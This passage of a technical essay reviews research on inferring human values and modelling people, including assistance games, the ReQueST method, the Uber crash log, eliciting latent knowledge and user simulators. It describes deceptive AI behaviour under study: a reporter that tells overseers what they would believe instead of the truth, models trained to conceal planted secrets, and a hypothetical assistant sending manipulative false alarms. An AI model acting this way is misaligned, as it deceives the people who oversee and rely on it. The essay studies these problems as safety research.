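$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde\theta - \theta^{*}\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

$\theta^{*}$ stands for the person's true values and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, while $\pi^{*}$ is how the person behaves and $\tilde\pi$ is how the assumed model predicts someone with the same values would behave. The Kullback-Leibler divergence on the right measures the gap between the actual and predicted behavior, averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. Halving that gap halves the bound. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if valuing something more makes an action less attractive, valuing it even more never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give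 a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

They then ran experiments in grid mazes and in the video game Lunar Lander, where the task was to infer the location of the player's intended landing pad. The ten players mostly failed to allow for gravity, so they often crashed before flying far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these flights. As they moved the assumed human model in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation, the inferred location became steadily more accurate, with no sudden failures.

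This is good evidence that improving a human model improves the inferred values, given the right normative assumptions. But Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one set of values, so their result does not address the earlier problem. Their measure also compares the values, not the consequences of acting on them, and they note that small differences in values lead to large losses in some environments.

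Helping people based on a wrong model of them can be worse than not helping. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies simulated people who are still learning which of several options pays best. An assistant with the correct model of how they learn improved the results of all four kinds of suboptimal learner. When its model treated them as if they already knew which option paid best and merely made random errors, some learners did worse than with no assistance.

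One response is to stop inferring values. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, roughly how much their actions can affect what happens later. Such an assistant might put the pills and the alarm's off switch within reach and let the person decide whether to use them. It doesn't have to guess whether they want the drug, but the approach makes another normative assumption, that more control is good for them.

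### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Developers train chat assistants' reward models on people's ratings rather than their everyday behaviour. Ratings are more direct evidence of values, but they depend on what the rater thinks the AI did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball could still use their approval as evidence that they wanted it held.

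Lang and Forré describe each outcome by a list of features. An evaluator who sees $o$ gives the score

$$G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega)$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the evaluator believes feature $\omega$ is present and $R(\omega)$ is how much they value it. The score they would want the AI to maximise uses the true strengths $\lambda_\omega$ in place of the believed ones. If a developer knows $\epsilon$, they can solve for $R$ and then apply it to $\lambda$.

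In a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented scores, an evaluator values working code at +3 and a security vulnerability at −5 but does not always notice the vulnerability.

| Code | What it contains | What the evaluator believes | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 3 |
| B | Works, hidden vulnerability | Works | 3 |
| C | Works, obvious vulnerability | Works, vulnerability | −2 |

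A learner that has only A and B, and attributes each score to what the code contains, infers that vulnerabilities are harmless. A learner that models the evaluator's beliefs does better, because it infers that the two scores contain no information about vulnerabilities, but it still can't rule out any value for them, even a positive one. With C added, this learner can attribute the drop from 3 to −2 to the vulnerability, recover its value of −5, and correct B's score to −2. The learner without a belief model has to reconcile B's 3 with C's −2, and a least-squares fit puts the vulnerability's value at −2.5.

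In general, it is enough that the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of feature lists the evaluator believed at some point. The evaluator can miss a flaw many times, provided they recognise the same kind of flaw elsewhere and the developer knows in which cases they recognised it and in which they missed it.

This seems to me the most promising use of a separate human model in learning values, because what an evaluator noticed is a question of fact that a developer can investigate, for example by asking the evaluator.

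The work is theoretical so far, and nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about. Lang and Forré show that a developer can replace the exact model with a richer one, provided that the richer model can represent the evaluator's concepts and beliefs and the scores still leave no ambiguity. They suggest building the richer model from large pretrained models. The method still relies on a normative assumption that evaluators score honestly, by adding up what they value in what they believe they saw.

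### Learning values before acting, or while acting

In the methods described so far, a developer first infers a reward function, and a policy then maximises it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed combining the two steps in what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The robot does not know at the start what the person wants, so it has to learn this while helping.

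Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that an assistant that learns what a person wants while helping them is better than one that learns a reward model first, because it can ask, wait and keep its options open. Suppose the medicine assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the person is forgetful and wants the pill, and a 40% chance that they do not want it. A reminder is worth +1 if they want the pill and −1 if they do not, silence is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.1 because it annoys them. Reminding them without asking has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Asking first, and then reminding them only if they want the pill, has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the developer had trained a reward model in advance and passed on only the average value of a reminder, 0.2, the policy would have sent the reminder without asking.

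The assistant also has a reason not to ask too much. Once it is more than 90% sure that the person wants the pill, the burden of asking outweighs the benefit. *A sketch of helpfulness theory with equivocal principals* describes it as provable that the assistant in an assistance game has an incentive to ask questions only as they become relevant, and to prefer plans that preserve options. While unsure, it might order a week's supply of the drug instead of three months' worth. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) similarly argues that an assistant that learns a person's biases and values while advising them can concentrate on the uncertainties that affect its next decisions.

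This is a case against separating learning values from choosing actions, but a weak case against a separate predictor, because the assistant still has to predict how a person with each possible set of values would answer. If people say yes out of politeness and the human model doesn't allow for it, asking will mislead the assistant. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistance games remove the incentives for deception that come with learning from human feedback. It also explains that researchers had tried these games only in simple settings because larger ones require accurate models of people and very difficult planning under uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, in which the assistant sees only the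 person's actions.

Defenders of the two-stage design can reply that a fixed reward model is easier to check. An overseer can run it on a thousand test cases before deployment, find that it scores a false alarm too highly, and correct it. The test results stay valid because the model doesn't change during use. If an assistant instead updates its estimate of a person's values during each conversation, the overseer has to check how it learns, which is harder to test case by case. Armstrong and Mindermann mention interpretability as one reason to learn a reward function instead of copying behaviour, and note that a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task. This advantage is smaller for today's reward models, which are large neural networks that an overseer can test but cannot simply read.

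The policy also cannot change a fixed reward model. *Reward function learning: the value function* compares a fixed reward model to a read-only list of what is right, and one that keeps updating to a list that the reader can edit. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the product. A medicine assistant that updated on everything the person did could likewise talk them out of wanting the drug, and then count their contentment as success. In a well-specified assistance game, the assistant would gain nothing by doing this, because the person's values are fixed and the assistant would account for its own role in producing the contentment. But that protection depends on the human model being right about how persuasion affects people.

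A developer could partly combine the two designs. The assistant could ask questions and act on the answers within a conversation, but the developer would change the reward model only between versions, after people have reviewed what the assistant learned. The assistant would then adapt more slowly to people whose values the reward model gets wrong.

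## What an overseer gains from a separate predictor

People reviewing a reward model between versions need test cases, and the most informative ones are often events that nobody wants to happen. A separate predictor can simulate those events. It can also help investigators trace a failure to its source, let a developer change a system's values without teaching it about the world again, and check what another system is about to do. The evidence for these benefits is uneven, and each requires a forecast that someone can read.

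### Reviewing behaviour before it happens

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). The method first trains a predictor on recorded behaviour, which in the experiments came from random actions. A search procedure then uses the predictor to generate short hypothetical episodes. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, a reward model learns from the labels, and the search generates new episodes. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, the developer deploys an agent that plans with the predictor and chooses the actions that the reward model scores highest.

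The search looks for the episode $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label for the episode would be, $p$ is how likely the episode is according to the predictor, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism matters. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of $J$. The examples in the last column apply them to the medicine assistant.

| The search looks for episodes that | Purpose | Possible query |
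|---|---|---|
| Several copies of the reward model score differently | Settle doubtful cases | A reminder that exaggerates a real risk |
| Get the highest predicted reward | Catch behaviour that scores well but is bad | The false alarm |
| Get the lowest predicted reward | Add examples of serious harm | Advice to take a week's pills at once |
| Differ most from earlier queries | Cover unfamiliar ground | A call to the person's daughter |

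A policy would later seek out whatever earns the highest reward. Running that search first lets a person review what it finds while they can still correct the score.

One test used a square map with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite corner. The agent started near the goal during training and near the trap in the final test. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe position, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Earlier methods, which collected labels only on what the agent actually did in training, learned to recognise none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence for prediction than it looks, because the successful runs set $\lambda$ to zero, which let the search place the agent anywhere on the map, whether or not it could get there. The researchers also describe the set-up as a sanity check.

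The video game Car Racing is a better test, because ReQueST worked best there when every query had to follow the predictor's forecasts. It again beat the earlier methods, which seldom left the road and so learned little about leaving it. It also beat choosing queries at random from the same predictor, so the choice of queries mattered too. But in all these experiments, a program that knew the true reward took the place of the person.

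Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced that program with paid contractors. The task was to collect three apples in a 3D arena, seen in the first person. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to collect data for the predictor. Contractors spent another ten hours judging simulated clips by drawing a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near danger. In an arena with open edges, the resulting agent ate two apples on average. A standard reinforcement-learning agent ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Counting the contractors' own falls, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than standard reinforcement learning.

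In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined the reward. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart and collected hardly any apples. The ReQueST agent took its rewards from the finished reward model, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks. It was the only agent that could do the task.

Rahtz and colleagues named real robots as the next test. Predictors have improved greatly since then. Dreamer 4, for example, learned to simulate Minecraft from recordings, although its designers used the simulated play to train a policy and did not ask people to judge it. Even with better simulation, the method's main assumption is still that a person can recognise an unsafe situation on seeing it, but Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways people cannot recognise.

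### Tracing a failure to the forecast

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor and found that the company had not adequately managed the system's known limits in classifying pedestrians and predicting their paths.

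The investigators could be this specific because the system logged its classification, its forecast and its plan separately.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
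| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the woman early enough, but it discarded the record of where she had been each time it reclassified her, so it kept treating a moving person as a new object. It also wasn't designed to assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. For most of that time, continuing to drive was a reasonable plan given the forecast, because a car doesn't need to brake for a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

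The system also had a fault in how it chose its actions. When avoiding a crash required braking harder than its limits allowed, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the crash was still unavoidable, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, instead of braking as hard as it could to reduce the impact.

Uber repaired the two faults separately. The new predictor kept an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed for people crossing anywhere. The new braking rule dropped the pause and allowed harder braking. When Uber simulated the crash with later software, the car recognised the woman from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time.

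The simulation does not show which repair mattered more, but the logged speeds allow a rough estimate. The better forecast alone would have prevented the collision, because at 88 metres the car had about twice the distance it needed to stop, even under the old limits, and the one-second pause would not have applied. With only the new braking rule, the car would have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and probably still hit her, at about 23 mph instead of 39 (ignoring any delay in the brakes).

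This is strong evidence that separate outputs help people locate faults. If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering, the investigators would have had only the images and the steering to examine, unless they could extract a world model from the policy. But the right rule for one part can depend on the quality of the other. Uber had introduced the pause because it worried about false alarms, which are a fault of the forecast. The log also helped only after the crash, and the operator received no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

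### Changing the values and keeping the forecast

If the developer of the medicine assistant raises the penalty for deception from 0.1 to 0.3, the assistant switches from the false alarm to the gentle reminder. The developer doesn't need to learn anything new about the person, because the forecasts have not changed.

Reddy and colleagues argue, but do not show experimentally, that one predictor could in this way serve any number of later tasks, so any unsafe situations encountered while collecting its data would not have to be repeated for each task. In the 3D arena, reusing the predictor for a second task might save a developer the 160 hours of exploration, leaving only something like the ten hours of judging to repeat.

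How much a separate predictor saves depends on its training data. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to explore the whole arena instead of just collecting apples, so that the forecasts would cover it. A medicine predictor trained only on records of gentle reminders would be of little use for predicting what happens after a false alarm, and new values may favour actions that nobody has recorded. MuZero has a further problem, because its model is reliable mainly for policies close to its own.

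When the reward changes, an overseer can keep the predictor but may have to retrain the policy. A policy trained inside the predictor, such as Dreamer's actor, needs retraining, though this can happen in simulation. The agent in the 3D arena had no trained policy. It simulated 128 random sequences of actions, carried out the first half of the best one, and planned again, so a new reward model took effect at once.

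### Checking another system's actions

The Uber car contained another predictor, Volvo's built-in emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system disabled it during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they assume perfect sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command would take priority. Both systems were active when Uber resumed road tests in December 2018.

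A checker like this does not need to know how the main system chose its action. It needs only a forecast and a limit:

$$\text{block } a \text{ if } P(\text{harm} \mid s, a) > c$$

The research nonprofit LawZero proposes a guardrail of this form for AI agents. A checker trained separately from the agent may be less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. Choosing the limit $c$ and deciding what counts as harm are still value judgments. A low limit blocks many harmless actions, and the same problem of false alarms led Uber to delay its braking.

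For a car, harm is a collision, which sensors can record. For the medicine assistant, a developer might want to block any message that is likely to leave the person with a false belief. The checker would then have to predict false beliefs, which no sensor records. A count of the remaining pills would show that the message worked, but not that it had frightened the person with a lie.

### What a readable forecast can leave out

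An overseer cannot review a forecast that exists only as an internal code, such as MuZero's hidden state. Dreamer's decoder turns such a code into pictures that an overseer can review, but an accurate picture can still mislead.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Human overseers judge the forecasts, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to them. Many sequences are too complicated for them to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond and put a perfect picture of it in front of the lens. An accurate predictor would then forecast a video in which the diamond looks safe. The predictor must have represented the picture internally to get that video right, but the overseers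 see only a diamond in the forecast video.

The obvious remedy is for developers to add an output section, called a *reporter*, that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. But two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has represented into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

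| Case | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the vault stops a thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Training: a thief tapes a crooked photo over the lens | An obvious photo | No | No |
| In use: a thief installs a perfect picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The first three rows don't distinguish the two reporters, but the overseer needs the right answer in the fourth. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

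A predictor of people may be especially prone to this, because a human simulator needs a model of what an evaluator would believe, and a good human model already provides much of one. Lang and Forré would use such a model to correct an evaluator's scores, which helps as long as the developer keeps the evaluator's beliefs separate from the facts, whereas a human simulator reports those beliefs as facts.

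Christiano and colleagues agree that more cameras would help, but they are unwilling to rely on cameras alone. A capable enough system might find plans that produce misleading footage on every camera, and the overseer would have to keep adding sensors to guard the diamond from the system that is supposed to protect it.

### Attempts to get an honest reporter

Several early proposals tried to make training favor the direct translator. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator answers "yes" for every convincing video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could defeat this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers a person would find plausible. Its answers would then vary without being honest. Another proposal, whose contributors included Varma and Kumar, was to make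 the predictor rely on the reporter's output, so that a human simulator would discard information and make the forecasts worse. This approach requires training situations in which a person's understanding is not enough to predict well.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the original worry into a theorem. In slightly simplified notation, the two kinds of reporter give these answers about an unknown fact $Y$:

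$$\text{honest: } \arg\max_y P_A(Y=y \mid o_A) \qquad\quad \text{simulator: } \arg\max_y P(Y=y \mid o_E)$$

$P_A$ stands for the AI's own beliefs, $o_A$ for the information it has and $o_E$ for the information the evaluator has. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible on the training objective is a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that does not favour any one of several equally capable systems may still produce a simulator. Friedl and colleagues conclude that training based only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, including in systems that only answer questions and do not act.

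The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often training would go wrong in practice. It also does not rule out methods that look inside the network, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback. They assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, which may make the problem easier than it really is.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are more encouraging, though they tackle easier versions of the problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user being a woman, while denying that they knew it. They then gave an auditor various tools for uncovering the secret. The most effective was writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which requires no access to its internals. The researchers could check the auditor's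 guess because they had planted the secret, whereas nobody could make such a check for the perfect picture in the vault.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared the probability a model states with a belief inferred from many of its answers. The stated probability achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance in the best models, but much less in weak ones. This suggests that a developer can often ask a capable model for its forecast directly. But the inferred belief also came from the model's outputs, so a model that consistently gave the answers a person would give could score equally well.

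A tougher check compares a model's stated probabilities with its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes asking for each in a separate conversation. If the actions help to predict the truth even after accounting for the stated probabilities, the model has information that it did not report. Suppose the medicine assistant always forecasts the same chance that a false alarm will work, but sends one mainly on days when it does work. Its choices would show that it can predict people better than its forecasts suggest. The check works only in cases where someone eventually learns the truth.

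Other researchers read the network directly, using an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work in which a simple linear model used a network's activations to predict whether the network's answers were correct, while the network's written confidence was almost uninformative. But an oracle also learns from examples with known answers, so it may generalise badly for the same reason as any other reporter. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

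*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses only the model's behaviour and varies the evaluator. The developer trains the model under several labelled levels of oversight, then, in use, asks for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. Whether this works depends on how the model generalises beyond the best evaluator used in training, and under the theorem, feedback cannot guarantee that it will do so correctly.

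In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would either make significant progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation behind their work, now has the broader aim of explaining mechanically why a network behaves as it does and using the explanation to predict what it will do in new situations. Such an explanation could reveal, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the method ARC hopes to develop, which would detect structure as training adds it to the network, then use that structure to estimate the network's behaviour.

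In 2025, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi objected in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that nobody knew how to divide a limited budget for explanation among the many things a network does. A later reply argues that the plan has become more concrete and no longer needs such a division. The method is still far from use on large models. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that people can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a type of maths problem but cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%.

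## Whether one network can do both jobs well

Most experiments since 2024 have found that post-training, which turns a predictor of human text into an assistant, makes the network worse at predicting people. An overseer who asks the assistant how people will react to its message, to avoid building a second predictor, may therefore get worse forecasts. It is less clear how much worse, in which situations, and whether the cause is using one network for both jobs or training it for only one of them.

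### Assistants predict text less well

The standard measure of a text predictor is *perplexity*. For a real document of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

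Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of the base models Llama 2 and OLMo, and of assistants built from them with human feedback. The assistants were worse at predicting web pages, scientific papers, news published after the models' release, and even collections of chats with assistants, the kind of text that post-training is meant to produce. To test whether the assistants still had the ability but weren't using it, the researchers trained every model further on the same text. The assistants still did worse. The loss may not be permanent, but it was not easy to reverse.

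They also found that when an assistant continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model. If those probabilities held at each of 20 steps, the assistant would produce the most likely token every time in 12% of continuations, and the base model in less than 0.1%. On text written by people, the assistants spread their probability slightly more widely than the base models did. So post-training had mainly made the assistants better at predicting their own text.

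Li and colleagues collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts and found that, on average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of an assistant's replies to a prompt. They call the longer recurring passages *anchor spans* and compare them to an outline that the rest of the reply fills in. For example, a medicine assistant might always ask about side effects near the start and recommend a pharmacist near the end, whatever it said in between.

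Li and colleagues argue that acting requires a model to favor a narrower range of continuations than prediction does. A base model samples from everything that might plausibly come next, and one odd token can send the rest of a long document off course. To write a coherent answer or pursue any goal over many steps, a system has to rely on its own later steps, so it benefits from sticking to continuations it can finish. A predictor has to keep every possible outcome at its true probability, including the messy ones. They conclude that some trade-off between the two is unavoidable in a network of fixed capacity.

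What an assistant should write and what people are likely to write are two different distributions, but that doesn't rule out one network learning both. The network could produce a narrow distribution when it continues the assistant's turn and a broad one when it continues the user's turn, provided that the input marks whose turn it is, as chat formats do. But developers normally exclude the user's turns from the training loss, so nothing in post-training keeps the broad distribution accurate.

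### Predicting what people do in games

Internet text is only indirect evidence about behaviour. Shapira and colleagues tested how well 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an assistant from the same developer, predicted 10,050 decisions that real people made in multi-round games.

| Game | What the person decides | Decisions | Base model wins | Assistant wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum that loses value each round | Whether to accept a split | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
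| Persuasion, 20 rounds | Whether to buy from a seller who may be lying about quality | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation over a price | Whether to accept, reject or trade with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, 10 rounds | Whether to cooperate, or which option to coordinate on | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

Each forecast comes from the model's probabilities for the decision words, rescaled to add up to 1. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54, "reject" 0.36 and all other words 0.10, it forecasts a 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 60%, chance of acceptance. The researchers calculated how strongly each model's forecasts correlated with what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. Base models had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons, and assistants had the higher correlation in 22.

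This result held when both kinds of model got the same prompt format. In the main test, each got its usual format, which is plain text for base models and text with special markers around each turn for assistants. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both got plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both got the assistant's chat format, which the base models had never been trained on.

Changing the instructions made just as little difference. When the researchers told the models to predict what a human would do in the bargaining and negotiation games, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons. Base models also stayed far ahead when the models were told to play a selfish, emotional or naive person. In these tests, at least, telling an assistant to switch to predicting humans wasn't enough to make it do both jobs well.

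The result reversed in simpler situations. The assistants won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. They were also ahead in the first round of the longer games. In bargaining, assistants won the first-round comparisons by 61 to 32, while base models won the later-round comparisons by 82 to 4.

### Why approval spoils some forecasts and improves others

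Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to a *normative bias*. Raters approve of replies that are fair, cooperative and sensible, so post-training moves a model's forecasts towards behaviour that people endorse. In a one-round game, people act roughly as game theory recommends. Their choices correlated at 0.62 with the theoretical equilibrium, and the assistants' forecasts correlated with it more strongly than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28). Once people have a history with an opponent, they bluff, retaliate and return favours, and forecasts of approved behaviour miss much of this.

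The earlier formula for the best policy shows how one shift could have both effects. It multiplies the starting model's odds of giving a reply by a factor that depends on how much raters like that reply. Suppose post-training does the same to forecasts, multiplying the odds of the approved choice by seven (roughly the effect of a score gap of 0.4 when $\beta$ is 0.2). The numbers below are invented.

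| Situation | People who make the approved choice | Base model's forecast | Forecast after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late round, after an insulting offer | 40% | 40% | 82% |
| Almost everyone agrees | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| One-round game with a textbook answer | 85% | 60% | 91% |

The shift towards approved behaviour makes the forecast for the late round much worse, barely affects the case where almost everyone agrees, and improves the forecast for the textbook game. Shapira and colleagues point out that if post-training had simply damaged the network's knowledge, assistants should have predicted worse in every case. But textbooks discuss one-round games at length, so the assistants may also have learned the standard answers without any general shift.

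Another limit of the study is that only 235 of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs across four groups of games) passed its filters. Besides meeting the 80% rule for decision words, a pair had to include at least one model whose forecasts reached a correlation of 0.3. Base models won most comparisons at every filter setting the researchers tried, so the choice of cut-off probably doesn't explain their lead. But base models are sensitive to the prompt's format, which is a practical weakness. When a prompt didn't end in a half-finished data field for the model to fill in, the probability they gave to the decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%.

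The people in the study played against language models. In three of the four groups of games, the interface gave the opponent a human name, and in the fourth the players knew they might face a machine. This would be a serious flaw in a study of how people treat each other. It's less of a problem for predicting how people respond to an AI system, although most users of an assistant know they are talking to an AI.

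The scoring is a larger concern, because a model could halve all its forecasts without changing their correlation with people's choices. The expected-reward formula depends on the actual numbers, since a forecast of 0.35 instead of 0.70 could change which reminder the medicine assistant sends. The method also prevented the assistants from writing anything before they answered, which is not how anyone would use a current assistant to make a forecast. An assistant that could first reason about the opponent's record might do better.

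*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes answering as a person would (emulation) from describing how a population's answers are distributed (estimation), and reports that base models and assistants have different strengths. It also cites earlier evidence that models describe the spread of opinion more accurately than they reproduce it when sampled repeatedly. An overseer may therefore get a better answer by asking the assistant what share of patients would take the pill than by having it play a hundred patients and counting their answers.

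Other studies support the main finding across more kinds of behaviour. *SimBench* (2025) compared models' answers with the spread of human answers to the same questions. Base models tended to be more accurate on questions that divided people, and instruction-tuned models on questions where people agreed, as the invented table would suggest. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training made models worse at matching human behaviour across model families, sizes and post-training methods. Base models improved with each generation, but the loss from post-training grew. Shapira and colleagues likewise found a wider gap in larger models. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. If limited capacity were the main cause, larger networks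 should have lost less.

### When an assistant plays the user

Simulating a user is harder than forecasting a yes or no, because the simulator has to write the person's next message. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built UserLM as an alternative to the usual method of having an assistant model role-play the user. They trained a base model with 8 billion parameters to write the user's side of 343,951 real conversations from WildChat. The model's input includes a short summary of what the user wants, and it learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply.

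UserLM imitated users better than assistants did in two tests. In one, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A person who wanted help would not normally supply it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, stayed in the user's role in only 39% of cases, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o mini and 94% for UserLM. Assistants playing users also seldom ended a conversation when the real user had. On a scale where 100 means matching every real ending without adding false ones, they scored between 1 and 15, and UserLM scored 64.

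Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulated users. Their evidence is weak, since it comes mostly from two comparisons, one between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and one between two sizes of Llama 3. The evidence is stronger that making an assistant larger doesn't make it a better simulated user.

An assistant's score depends on which model simulates the user. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o solve maths and programming problems for simulated users who revealed the task over several messages. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM varied its wording and pace more, as real users do, which probably explains part of the fall. But it also conveyed less of the necessary information (about 76%, against 85% for the GPT-4o simulator) and more often added demands that weren't in the original task. The experiment shows that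 the higher score depends on a cooperative user. Nobody measured how GPT-4o scored with real people on these problems, so we don't know whether the lower score is closer to the truth.

Another way to test a simulator is to see how it reacts to something new. A developer deciding whether to allow false alarms needs to forecast reactions to messages that no patient has yet received. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes an experiment at Google that randomly assigned shoppers to either a helpful shopping assistant or one that subtly misread their requests and searched badly. The researchers then gave some simulators examples from the helpful assistant only, and had them talk to the bad one.

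A simulator given only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. One that the researchers had fine-tuned on the human conversations became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, much as the real shoppers had. So did one that had no extra training but looked up and read similar human conversations before each message. This is some of the best evidence for using a single network, because it suggests that a general model can predict people noticeably better when it has good examples to read. But none of the simulators was fully convincing. A separate model trained to distinguish real from simulated conversations identified nearly all the simulated ones.

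Realistic messages may matter less if the developer only wants to know which assistant people will prefer. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulators' ratings of assistants with human ratings from 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. The best simulators were given a profile of the user's background and writing style, and their ratings reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with the human ones. Such details about the user may make up for some of what post-training removes.

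### Which simulated user trains the better assistant

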